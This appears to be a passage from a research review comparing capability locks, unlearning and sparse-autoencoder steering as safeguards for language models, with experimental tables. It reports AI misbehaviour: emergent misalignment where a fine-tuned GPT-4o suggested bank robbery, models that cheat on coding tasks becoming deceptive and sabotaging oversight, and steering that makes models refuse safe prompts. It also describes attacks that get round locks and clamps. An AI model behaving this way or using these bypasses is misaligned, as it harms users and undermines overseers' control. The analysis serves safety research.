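where $\delta$ is a change to the activations and $\epsilon$ limits its size. At each training step, the algorithm first looks for the small change that does most to undo the refusal. It improves this change 16 times, at the model's input and at four layers further up, and then adjusts the adapter so that the model refuses anyway. The reasoning is that a prompt designed to evade the lock has to work by shifting the activations, so training against the worst small shift should also protect against prompts nobody has thought of yet. The guarantee is only as wide as $\epsilon$, since a prompt may cause a larger shift than any the adapter met in training.

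Training takes only 100 steps, with two examples per step. Most of what the adapter needs is probably in the model already, since a chat model can usually refuse requests and mainly has to learn when to do so.

### Merging adapters without refusing everything

The simplest way to merge adapters is to add up their changes to the weights, but this tends to make the model refuse permitted requests too. Each adapter has learned to recognise a different subject, but they all push the model towards refusal. On a permitted request, each adapter's push may be too weak to change the answer, while the combined push from three adapters can be strong enough to make the model refuse.

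Locket limits the combined push with a cap on the spectral norm of the merged change. The spectral norm of a matrix, $\lVert \cdot \rVert_2$, is the greatest factor by which it can stretch any input, so it measures how hard an adapter can push in its strongest direction. For each layer, Locket finds the largest norm among the separate adapters and multiplies it by a setting $\tau$ to get the cap. If the sum exceeds the cap, Locket scales the whole sum down to it:

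$$\Delta W_{\text{merged}} = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\tau \max_i \lVert \Delta W^i \rVert_2}{\lVert \sum_i \Delta W^i \rVert_2}\right) \sum_i \Delta W^i$$

For example, if a layer has two adapters with norms of 1.0 and 0.8, and $\tau$ is 0.8, the cap is 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8. If the adapters are perfectly aligned, meaning they respond most to the same input and push in the same direction, their sum has a norm of 1.8. Locket multiplies the sum by 0.8 / 1.8, or about 0.44. The adapters then contribute about 0.44 and 0.36, so their combined norm is 0.8, which is less than the stronger adapter's norm of 1.0 before merging.

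If the two adapters instead respond to unrelated inputs and push in unrelated directions, the norm of the sum is only 1.0 and the scaling factor is 0.8, so each adapter keeps 80% of its strength instead of 44%. The cap therefore weakens adapters most when they reinforce one another, which is also when the model is most likely to refuse too much. But it shrinks the entire merged change in that layer, including the parts that help a single adapter recognise its own subject.

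He and colleagues compared this rule with eight standard merging methods on DeepSeek-7B-Math, unlocking one capability at a time and locking the other three. Seven methods made the model refuse nearly everything, including requests that used the unlocked capability. The eighth preserved the unlocked capability but failed to lock the others, whose average scores stayed between 0.29 and 0.48. Locket reduced the locked capabilities' scores to zero and kept the unlocked capability at or slightly above its original level.

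The right value of $\tau$ depends on which capabilities are locked. If it is too high, the model refuses permitted requests, and if it is too low, the model answers some requests it should refuse. He et al. tuned it separately for each combination and chose values between 0.5 and 0.9 for DeepSeek-7B-Math. Each new capability therefore adds only one adapter but can double the number of combinations to tune and check. Checking a setting takes far less compute than training a model, but a provider with ten capabilities would have over a thousand combinations to check.

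Instead of merging, Pathmanathan and Huang train a hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of another, to write a single adapter for whichever set of safety policies the provider selects. In a test with three policies, it also worked for pairs that were never switched off together in the training data. However, detaching or changing an adapter can undo only what the adapter added. When they switched off the policy on violence, a seven-billion-parameter model remained about as safe on violent requests as before, because the underlying model already refused them.

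### Scores before and after locking

He and colleagues tested four capabilities, each with a public dataset. They measured mathematics and general knowledge by the share of correct answers, and SQL and summarisation by how many words the output shared with a reference answer. The general knowledge questions come from MMLU. Other researchers use these questions to check for side effects, but here they also represent a capability to lock. In the table, each column after the first set of scores shows the model with one capability locked.

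| Model and capability tested | No lock | Mathematics locked | SQL locked | Summarisation locked | MMLU locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B-Math: mathematics | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| SQL | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Summarisation | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| MMLU | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct: mathematics | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
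| SQL | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Summarisation | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| MMLU | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.00 |

A third model, DeepSeek-7B-Coder, went from 0.96 to zero on SQL, the only capability tested on it. The locked MMLU scores are zero, below the level of guessing, because the model refuses to choose an option, so they are not evidence that the knowledge is missing.

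He et al. compared Locket with password locking, which also makes the model refuse, but does so by fine-tuning the model itself. The table shows the results on DeepSeek-7B-Math with two and three capabilities locked.

| Capability | No lock | Mathematics and SQL locked: password | Same: Locket | Mathematics, SQL and summarisation locked: password | Same: Locket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
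| SQL | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Summarisation | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| MMLU | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The password-based mathematics lock worked perfectly on its own but nearly disappeared once SQL was locked as well. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, locking only mathematics with a password also damaged abilities that weren't locked, reducing the SQL score from 0.88 to 0.01 and the MMLU score from 0.67 to 0.06. He and colleagues attribute these failures to retraining the whole model, since learning one refusal can overwrite what the model learned before. Locket leaves the original weights unchanged.

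The comparison is convincing within its limits, but password locking is a weak baseline. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) used such models mainly to test whether auditors could uncover hidden capabilities, so the locks were meant for researchers to open. A stronger baseline would be a classifier that recognises mathematics questions and returns the same refusal without changing the model.

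### When locks interfere with each other

The clearest side effects were between mathematics and MMLU. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, locking MMLU reduced the mathematics score from 0.28 to 0.22, and locking SQL as well reduced it to 0.21. He and colleagues report a loss of at most 7%, by which they mean percentage points. The drop from 0.28 to 0.21 is a quarter of the original score, which a customer who had paid for mathematics would probably notice.

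He and colleagues attribute the interference to overlap, since MMLU includes mathematics questions. They later released adapters for DeepSeek-7B-Math and removed the mathematics subjects from MMLU. They then measured a mathematics score of 0.43 with the MMLU lock attached and 0.42 without it. FriendliAI's copy of their page on the mathematics lock lists an MMLU score of 0.49 with and without the lock. These figures fit the explanation, but interference on DeepSeek-7B-Math had been slight from the start. They don't show whether overlap caused the interference on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where it was worst.

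Overlap also doesn't explain all of the MMLU loss in the larger test. He and colleagues locked up to three capabilities in a version of Llama-3-70B-Instruct compressed to four bits per weight. Scores on the locked capabilities all fell to zero. MMLU fell from 0.81 to 0.79 when they locked mathematics, to 0.78 when they added SQL and to 0.75 when they added summarisation. Two-thirds of the loss came from adding the locks on SQL and summarisation, which have little to do with MMLU.

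Small losses can add up in this way because the model answers correctly only if the right option scores highest. Suppose the right option is 1.0 ahead of the next best, and each of two locks cuts that lead by 0.6. Either lock alone leaves the right option 0.4 ahead, so a test of accuracy detects no damage, but both together put it 0.2 behind. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) uses this effect to prove that there is no general limit on the damage from combining locks. In the worst case, locks that cause no errors separately can together make the model fail every question it was supposed to still answer correctly.

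They also observed the effect in practice, with a lock that has no adapters. The lock builds on *No More, No Less* (2026), which restricts how much of a network's internal computation a request can use. They split a model's MLP matrices into ordered components, and a user's profile switches off the later components in a few chosen places. A user under two restrictions gets the stricter setting at every place. Under a combined biology and chemistry lock, Qwen3-1.7B missed 3 of the 92 related college-level questions that it had answered correctly under each lock alone. On questions set aside for the final test, combining locks never gave back more than 2.4 percentage points of the suppression that a single lock had achieved.

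In Locket, by contrast, locks can start to leak as their number grows. He and colleagues extended their test on DeepSeek-7B-Math to eight capabilities by adding law, history, psychology, politics and philosophy, all from MMLU. Up to four locks worked perfectly. With six, the model still scored 0.09 on law, 0.12 on history and 0.08 on psychology. If it was about as accurate as usual when it failed to refuse, it must have answered roughly an eighth to a quarter of the questions in those subjects. With seven locks, philosophy was the only subject still permitted, and its score had fallen from 0.49 to 0.34. With all eight, every score was zero, but a model that refuses everything would also score zero.

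He and colleagues consider this reasonably scalable and in line with earlier work on merging adapters, which found losses of up to 15% when merging about eight. They locked the subjects in a single order, so they tested only eight of the 255 possible combinations.

### Would the lock work on a dangerous capability?

The Locket paper suggests several uses in safety. A provider could lock dangerous capabilities for most users, release new capabilities to one group at a time, or withhold medical and legal advice where regulators have not approved it. The paper doesn't test any of these uses. Its experiments lock mathematics, SQL, summarisation and general knowledge, which are harmless and unusually easy to tell apart. The SQL requests come with a description of a database table, and the general-knowledge questions, taken from MMLU, come with four lettered options. An adapter could therefore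 learn to refuse requests based mostly on their format rather than their subject.

The eight-capability test is closer to what a safety lock would have to do, because its five extra subjects share the same multiple-choice format and differ mainly in content. It is also the test in which the locks leaked and damaged a permitted subject. Virology and immunology have far more in common than law and psychology, so a lock on one may well damage the other more.

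Another difficulty is that a single request can need both permitted and forbidden knowledge. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control* suggests that all-or-nothing refusal is a poor fit for such requests. Refusing the whole request may be acceptable for a paywall, but a vaccine researcher would often need the permitted part of the answer, which Locket cannot provide.

Vanagas and colleagues did use hazardous-knowledge questions, from WMDP, and their results show that a lock may not carry over to new questions. They chose their profiles on one half of the questions and tested them on the other half, where the suppression was at most half as strong. For cybersecurity, they found no profile that suppressed the answers without degrading the model's general writing too much, and the best one had no effect on the new questions. He and colleagues tuned $\tau$ on 100 examples from each test set,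 so their final scores include examples used to choose the settings. This probably inflated the scores only a little, because their search was much lighter and used a small share of the data.

Locket's most impressive result is its resistance to attack. Across four automated attack methods, He and colleagues report success rates of at most 5% against Locket and between 12% and 97% against password locking. They counted an attack as successful if the reply lacked refusal words such as "sorry" or "unable". This can overstate or understate the danger, because a nonsense reply counts as a success and a reply that apologises and then solves the problem counts as a refusal. The percentages therefore don't show how many replies would have been useful to an attacker. The page for the released MMLU adapter says that no prompt gets around the lock, which is more than the evidence supports.

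He and colleagues attacked only models with a single lock, and they describe the result as an upper bound on robustness. Customers whose models have several locks may therefore find them easier to break, particularly as merging can cut each adapter to less than half its trained strength. A provider selling access to a mathematics tutor can tolerate giving away one answer in twenty, but that rate might be far too high for a capability that could help someone spread a disease.

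## Is a lock more precise and easier to undo than a weight edit?

A lock is not necessarily more precise or easier to undo than a weight edit. A developer who keeps the old weights can undo any edit, and some of the more precise suppression so far comes from a method that trains it into the weights. People who favour locks usually claim that a lock achieves the same result as an edit with less damage, and that the developer can remove it later. *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls run-time steering a reversible alternative to editing weights, and warns that permanent edits can have side effects that are difficult to predict or reverse.

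### RMU, the standard weight edit

Papers on clamping usually compare it with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). RMU fine-tunes a model so that forbidden text produces useless activations at one chosen layer, while other text produces the same activations as before. The loss has a term for each goal:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\lVert h_{\text{new}}(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\lVert h_{\text{new}}(x_r) - h_{\text{old}}(x_r) \rVert^2$$

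Here $h_{\text{new}}$ is the activation at that layer in the model being trained, and $h_{\text{old}}$ is the activation in a frozen copy of the original model. The texts $x_f$ come from the forget set and the texts $x_r$ from the retain set. The direction $u$ is random but fixed during training, $c$ sets how far along $u$ the activations should go, and $\alpha$ sets how much the retain set counts.

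If the layer's activations had only two numbers, with $u = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $c = 10$, training would pull every forget-set token's activation towards (8, 6), wherever it started. The later layers would receive nearly the same numbers for a question about smallpox as for one about influenza. A clamp changes an activation only along the chosen features, whereas RMU trains the model to replace the whole activation.

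In CUT, a predecessor of RMU, Li and colleagues compared the model's activations for "You are a novice at bioterrorism" with those for "You are an expert at bioterrorism", and pushed its activations on the forget set towards the novice. They expected this to be more precise than using a generic direction. CUT, not RMU, produced the near-chance WMDP-Bio score that they reported for Zephyr-7B. RMU uses a random direction instead and still suppresses answers. As with the random clamps on gemma-2b-it, recognising the forbidden text may matter more than the direction of the push.

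RMU is an unreliable baseline because its results vary a great deal with the model and the tuning. In *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026), RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP-Bio score only from 64.7% to 45.2%, while its MMLU score fell from 58.9% to 51.2%. In Khoriaty and colleagues' test on gemma-2-2b, RMU suppressed far more of the targeted knowledge without lowering MMLU. Papers that report RMU's scores often present a rival method, so a lock that outperforms RMU in one paper might well do worse than RMU in another.

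Kim and colleagues also found a reason that any single-layer intervention is a compromise. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on facts about invented authors and another on the same material without the facts to be forgotten. The second copy predicted 61% of the answer tokens on the forgotten facts without help. When they transplanted a single activation from the first copy into the middle of the second, it predicted all of them. That activation therefore already contained the complete answer, and the later layers only had to read it out.

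The layer at which this happened varied widely between inputs. An edit at a fixed layer is therefore too late for some facts and so early for others that later layers can repair the damage. Kim and colleagues instead applied RMU at a layer chosen for each input. They compared the result with a model that had never seen the facts, using a statistical test in which 1 means no detectable difference. RMU's score rose from 0.09 to 0.39, with almost no change in the model's general usefulness. Clamps that act at one layer presumably have the same problem, which would help explain why they fail at the deeper layers.

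### The same kind of features, trained into the weights

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparison between the two approaches. Much like clamping, it first uses a sparse autoencoder to find internal features typical of the forbidden material, but it then trains the model to stop activating them.

For each feature, CRISP counts the tokens on which it is active in the forget set and in the retain set, and keeps the features with the largest difference. It then divides a feature's total activation on the forget set by its total on the retain set, and drops features for which this ratio is too low. The training loss is

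$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{coherence}}$$

The unlearning term is mainly the average activation of the chosen features on forbidden text, so training reduces that activation. The retain term penalises any change in the activations on permitted text, as in RMU. The coherence term does the same at the final layer for 20 harmless sentences close to the forbidden subject, so that the model can still write fluently about that subject.

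The choice of data matters as much as the loss. CRISP's retain set contains 5,000 abstracts on general biology rather than Wikipedia articles, and its forget set contains 5,000 abstracts on expert-level virology. Ashuach and colleagues tried 200 settings for each method, chose the best using half of the questions, and reported results on the other half to avoid the inflated scores that come from tuning on the test.

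The CRISP paper compared CRISP with RMU and with ELM, which trains a model to treat the forbidden subject as if it were a harmless one. The biology column covers high-school and college questions from MMLU. Another language model graded fluency from 0 to 2 on texts about the forbidden field and related fields.

| Model and method | WMDP-Bio (lower is better) | Biology (higher is better) | All of MMLU (higher is better) | Fluency (higher is better) |
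|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unmodified | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 55.3% | 0.25 |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B, unmodified | 55.3% | 55.3% | 46.3% | 1.07 |
| ELM | 27.8% | 40.5% | 35.8% | 0.14 |
| RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 0.76 |
| CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 46.3% | 0.92 |

After correction for guessing, Llama kept 14% of its WMDP-Bio performance and 95% of its biology performance under CRISP, compared with 22% and 83% under RMU. On Gemma, RMU suppressed WMDP-Bio performance slightly more than CRISP did, but it kept only 79% of biology performance, while CRISP kept 97%. When prompted to continue a sentence about viral replication, the RMU version of Llama broke down into repeated small words, and the ELM version produced "blah blah blah" followed by a refusal to discuss the subject. The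 CRISP version described how viruses use proteins to manipulate a host cell. CRISP still lowered the fluency score by more than a third, so a biologist would probably notice the edit.

The advantage is much smaller for cybersecurity. On Llama, CRISP lowered the WMDP score from 41.0% to 29.4%, and RMU lowered it to 33.7%. Computer science accuracy started at 54%, fell to 53% with CRISP and rose to 55% with RMU. These computer science scores are all whole numbers, which suggests a test of about 100 questions, so the methods differ by roughly two answers. On Gemma, the unedited model scored higher than all three edited versions on Ashuach and colleagues' overall measure, which combines suppression with preservation of everything the edit should leave intact.

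CRISP shows that a weight edit can be more precise than RMU. It doesn't show whether a clamp would do better or worse, because Ashuach and colleagues did not clamp the same features at run time as a control. Comparing their results with those for Dynamic SAE Guardrails doesn't settle this, because the two teams tested different questions and subjects. Neither team reports a separate score for harmless virology, where CUT did its worst damage.

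### Who can undo a change, and how quickly

CRISP changes the weights with a low-rank adapter, which Locket also uses. If the developer merges the adapter into the weights and publishes the result, the change is an edit. But a provider could also keep the adapter separate and attach it only for some users, and it would then act as a lock. Whether the change is reversible therefore depends more on how someone stores and serves it than on the change itself.

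A developer can easily reverse even a merged edit by loading the old checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), which restores the original exactly. The warning that edits can be difficult to reverse applies mainly to a developer who has kept training the model. Suppose a company makes a model unlearn virology in March, teaches it a new programming language in June and wants the virology back in September. The February checkpoint has the virology but not the programming language. Retraining the current model on virology might restore its test scores but would produce a third model with its own side effects. With an adapter or a clamp, the company can remove the restriction and keep the June training, although it may have to check that the lock still works on the updated model.

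The more distinctive advantage of a lock is that one copy of the model can serve people with different permissions at the same time, with the provider setting access for each user or even each request. A provider could also run an unlearned model beside the original and give each group the version it needs, so at least with only a few groups of users, a lock improves cost and speed but doesn't make anything new possible.

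A lock's effects are also easier to isolate. Testers can run the same model on the same prompt with the lock on and off, and any difference in the answer must come from the lock. They can compare an unlearned model with its original in the same way, but if the developer has since trained the unlearned model further, they can no longer tell whether the unlearning or the later training caused the difference.

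Easy removal is a disadvantage once other people have the weights. Ashuach and colleagues developed CRISP because anyone with the parameters can bypass a run-time intervention. Ideally, a developer who publishes weights would make a change that only the developer can undo. Weight edits come only somewhat closer to this than clamps do, because fine-tuning can often restore unlearned knowledge.

### When a feature does more than its name suggests

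The claim that locks are precise depends largely on each internal feature representing one thing. If the feature for viruses affects only how a model handles viruses, suppressing it should leave everything else unchanged. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* is the most thorough test of this idea on safety behaviour, with discouraging results.

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) worked with Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that already had extensive safety training. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on its sixth layer and asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They amplified each of these on a sample of other prompts, and feature 22373 increased refusals most consistently. In the main tests they clamped it on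 every token to a high value, 10 or 12, instead of a negative one. They also added the reconstruction residual back, so errors in the SAE's reconstruction can't explain the results.

| Phi-3 Mini | No steering | Safety instruction in the prompt | Feature held at 10 | Feature held at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
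| Successful attacks over several turns | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Steering made the model refuse far more harmful requests, including many written to trick it. It also made the model refuse most safe prompts at the higher setting, and more than halved its mathematics score. A plain instruction to consider safety was less effective against single harmful prompts, but it stopped slightly more multi-turn attacks and barely reduced accuracy.

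A refusal feature can be expected to cause some extra refusals of safe prompts. The loss of accuracy is more surprising, because O'Brien and colleagues found no case in which the steered model refused a benchmark question. Its scores fell in every broad area of MMLU, including harmless subjects such as mathematics, and it began to choose option C far more often than the others.

The damage was probably not specific to refusal. As a control, O'Brien and colleagues amplified a feature for Western philosophy, and on some tests this did even more damage. In one answer, the model credited the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Steering refusal in Llama 3.1 8B produced the same trade-off: refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts rose from 59.8% to 80.0%, while the MMLU score fell from 68.0% to 59.1%. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the features they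 tested are less modular than one would hope, though they do not claim to know why.

This evidence comes from amplifying a feature all the time, and suppressing one may have milder side effects. O'Brien and colleagues suggested steering only when a prompt looks dangerous, and the REINS experiments by Ding and colleagues show how much difference that makes.

REINS targets disguised harmful requests, such as a question about laundering money presented as one about crowdfunding a film. For each prompt, it lets the model start its answer, finds the features that contribute most to the harmful continuation and sets them to zero. It also strengthens a fixed set of refusal features at the start of the reply. On Qwen3.5-4B-Base, this cut harmful responses from 90.3% to 26.3% and raised clear refusals from 3.7% to 63.7%. Ding and colleagues' version of the O'Brien method, which only amplifies refusal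 features, left 65.0% of responses harmful, and another 19.0% were broken text.

When REINS was applied to every prompt, it lowered the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 40.0% to 35.1%, and the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 50.0% to 45.4%. Ding and colleagues then added a gate, which compares the features active on the prompt with the average pattern for harmful prompts and leaves the model unchanged if the match is poor. With the gate, the scores returned to 40.0% and 49.9%. Their measure of unintended changes to other outputs fell from 26.4% to 0.1%, while harmful responses rose only to 26.7%.

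The gate removed nearly all the side effects without making the intervention itself more precise, as conditional clamping had suggested. A permanent edit has no separate gate, so the model has to learn from the training data when the edit should apply. The two supposed advantages of a lock are connected here, since it does less damage largely because the system can leave it off.

Ding and colleagues also wrote a safe counterpart to each disguised prompt, such as a question about legitimate marketing for the same film. With the gate, the model refused these about as often as it had without steering. These prompts test the gate better than history questions do, but they leave out the harmful request. A gate that relies only on the prompt cannot distinguish a vaccine designer from an attacker when both type the same words.

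### Knowledge with two uses

Some of the imprecision comes from feature labels and some from the knowledge itself. Ashuach and colleagues found two features in Gemma that their method had selected as typical of dangerous biology, although a public catalogue describes one as related to flowers and the other to financial crises. The flower feature is also active on texts about viral replication, and the financial one on texts about poisoning and terrorism. An operator choosing features by their labels would have missed both, while suppressing them everywhere might have harmed the model's knowledge of botany and economics. Larger SAEs, better labels or a more careful choice of data might solve this kind of problem.

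Locks would not help where a dangerous task and a harmless one need the same fact. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the two share vocabulary, forms of expression and lines of reasoning, so an edit aimed at one also affects the other through their shared weights. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out that some proponents of unlearning assume a topic such as synthetic biology can be singled out for removal.

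Kim and colleagues illustrate the difficulty on a small scale with a test that uses invented contracts between companies. The model has to forget one contract and keep what it knows about the same companies from others. On Llama2-7B, RMU scored 0.01 out of 1 for how closely the resulting model matched one that had never seen the contract. Kim and colleagues' own method, which removes the answer at the layer where each input produces it, scored 0.80, so two facts about the same subject can be separated. But a contract between two companies is a fairly self-contained fact, unlike the ability to reason about how a virus spreads.

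When harmful and harmless uses depend on the same knowledge, the best argument for a lock is that it can restrict access by user instead of by use. It can withhold all of reverse genetics (reconstructing viruses from their genetic code) from the public and still give it to a vaccine laboratory. The lock's imprecision then doesn't affect approved users, but everyone else, such as a student who isn't on the approved list, loses the harmless uses too.

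### Limiting abilities or shaping goals

The main alternative to removing abilities is alignment training, which tries to give a model good goals, or at least make it act as if it had them. Refusal training is a simple example. A lock limits what the model can do to pursue whatever goals it has, without changing those goals.

The case for limiting a model's abilities resembles the principle of least privilege in computer security, that a program should have only the permissions its task requires, so that a fault or break-in does less harm. An assistant that books train tickets does not need viral genetics, and if it cannot access what it knows about the subject, it matters less whether it would refuse to share that knowledge.

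Phi-3 Mini complied with about four in ten of the harmful WildGuard prompts despite its alignment training. Li and colleagues tried an automated attack that searches for text to get past a model's refusals. It extracted the answer to a hazardous question from Yi-34B, an open chat model, in under 50 steps. With CUT applied, the model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours of computing. They tried only one question from biology and one from cybersecurity, and CUT is an edit rather than a lock, but the result shows how a second barrier could help when alignment training fails.

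However, a developer has to name a danger before locking it. CUT starts from a list of keywords such as "bioterrorism", and clamps and adapters also need a named target. Even a named danger may not be worth removing. Li and colleagues wrote questions on chemical weapons but did not try to make models unlearn the subject, because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities. They also note that removing knowledge of cybersecurity may hurt defenders as much as attackers. Alignment training doesn't need a complete list of dangers, because the developer hopes the model will apply what it has learned to cases nobody thought of, though it may not.

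*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly against relying on removing knowledge. Its first objection is that a model may rebuild what it has lost from what it still knows. If someone removes a particular route to a toxic chemical, a model that understands general chemistry might work out another, perhaps with different starting materials. Removing general chemistry would prevent this, but it would also make the model useless to chemists.

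The objection applies equally to a lock that leaves general chemistry available, and it becomes more serious as models get better at reasoning. Standard tests are poorly suited to detecting the problem. WMDP scores record only the model's immediate choice of letter, so a model that scores near chance could still reach the answer after several pages of reasoning. Barez and colleagues give only hypothetical examples and do not measure how often this happens, so the size of the problem remains unknown.

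Barez and colleagues further argue that some jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) depend on abilities the model needs for ordinary work. The ability to follow instructions in an unusual format, for instance, is useful to attackers, but no provider could lock it because almost everyone else finds it useful too. They also warn that several safety techniques applied together can interfere with each other and reduce performance further, much as merged locks do.

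Barez and colleagues argue that a model's values emerge from its knowledge and abilities as a whole, so removing selected pieces of knowledge cannot reliably correct them. A model disposed to deceive its users can do so about almost any subject. They see more promise in removing knowledge that bad behaviour depends on. For example, a model may behave well only because of knowledge that it is in training, and removing that knowledge could reveal how it would otherwise act. A reversible lock seems well suited to this test because the developer may want to restore the knowledge for ordinary use. Nobody has yet shown that a lock can hide something as diffuse as a model's knowledge of its own situation.

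### Suppressing a misaligned persona

Researchers at OpenAI have tried something between a capability lock and alignment training by suppressing a feature tied to misconduct instead of one tied to a subject. Betley and colleagues had earlier found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code made it malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

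To find out what had changed, they compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misconduct. Of the 2.1 million features in their SAE, they took the 1,000 whose activation had risen most and steered the model with each in turn. Ten had the strongest effect on misconduct, and the most influential of these appeared to represent a "toxic persona". It was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding its direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed the misconduct. They used the greatest steering strength that left at most 10% of the answers incoherent.

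This partly answers the objection that a lock only covers dangers on a list. Nobody had to list bank robbery, and the same feature worked on models trained on different kinds of bad advice. The persona label also has some independent support, because some reasoning models that Wang and colleagues rewarded for wrong answers mentioned characters such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) sets up the same kind of test on open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using published SAEs, so outsiders can check the idea more easily.

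Suppressing the feature leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged, so the misconduct can return once the steering stops. A further weight edit did better in this case. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on harmless examples, and 200 of them were enough to remove the misalignment they could measure. A provider who can retrain the model would have little reason to prefer permanent steering, which risks making its answers incoherent. Wang and colleagues put more emphasis on using the feature as an early warning, since it sometimes rose during training before their tests of the model's answers found anything wrong.

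The search also required a well-behaved copy of the model from before the bad fine-tuning. If a model acquired bad goals gradually throughout training, its developer would have no such copy to compare it with. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks also became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment in them. A developer who checked only for the toxic persona might miss this narrower kind of misconduct.

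## Is the locked capability still in the model?

The locked capability is usually still in the model. A clamp or a detachable adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, so the model can do everything it could before once the lock is removed. It is harder to determine how much of the capability can still be accessed while the lock is on, and whether unlearning, which does change the weights, removes any more of it than a clamp or adapter does.

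*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a paper from a 2026 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, reports the effects of suppressing a single French feature in Google's Gemma 3. The model stopped producing French but still understood it, and its MMLU performance did not drop. The paper concludes that suppressing a feature biases a model's output without changing its knowledge. A user could presumably still ask the locked model a question in French and get an answer in English.

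Writing French and understanding it are partly separate skills, though, so this result doesn't prove that the ability to write French survived. Proving that would require restoring the suppressed ability.

### Restoring an answer while the clamp is on

Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, tried to do this without switching the clamp off. They call a set of features a causal handle if changing it changes the model's behaviour, and a complete bottleneck only if the behaviour cannot come back while those features stay clamped. Most clamping experiments show that the chosen features are a causal handle, but a lock that has to withstand someone with access to the activations needs a complete bottleneck.

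The test starts from the activation after clamping and searches for a small addition, $\delta$, that brings the original behaviour back. The search can use all the model's activations and gradients, but it can't change the weights, lift the clamp or pick other features to clamp. For every clamped feature $j$, the addition must also satisfy

$$w_j \cdot \delta = 0$$

where $w_j$ is the direction along which the SAE's encoder detects the feature. Suppose the encoder detects a virus feature along (0.6, 0.8). Adding (4, −3) moves the activation by 5 units, but the encoder's reading of the feature stays the same, because 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. A real residual stream has so many dimensions that ruling out a few dozen directions leaves nearly all the others free.

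Cui and colleagues count only "valid flips", cases in which the unclamped model shows the behaviour and the clamp suppresses it. One of their four settings used a probe that classifies texts such as biographies and product reviews from the model's activations. Another used GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, on sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a bag to", where the right continuation is "Anna".

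| Setting | What the clamp suppressed | Restored under the constraint | Change in the clamped features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | The information the probe relies on | 74.9% on average | Mean reactivation of 0.002 (0.013 without the constraint) |
| WMDP-Bio | The correct option | 90 of 91 | None measured |
| Names in a sentence | The correct name | 37 of 37 | 1.6% reactivated |
| Refusal | Answers to harmful requests | 23 of 24 | Relative drift of 0.131 |

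The WMDP-Bio sample is smaller than it looks. Cui and colleagues used only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options and counted each order as a separate case, so the 91 flips could come from as few as four questions. They calculated their 95% confidence interval, 94.0% to 99.8%, as if all 91 were independent.

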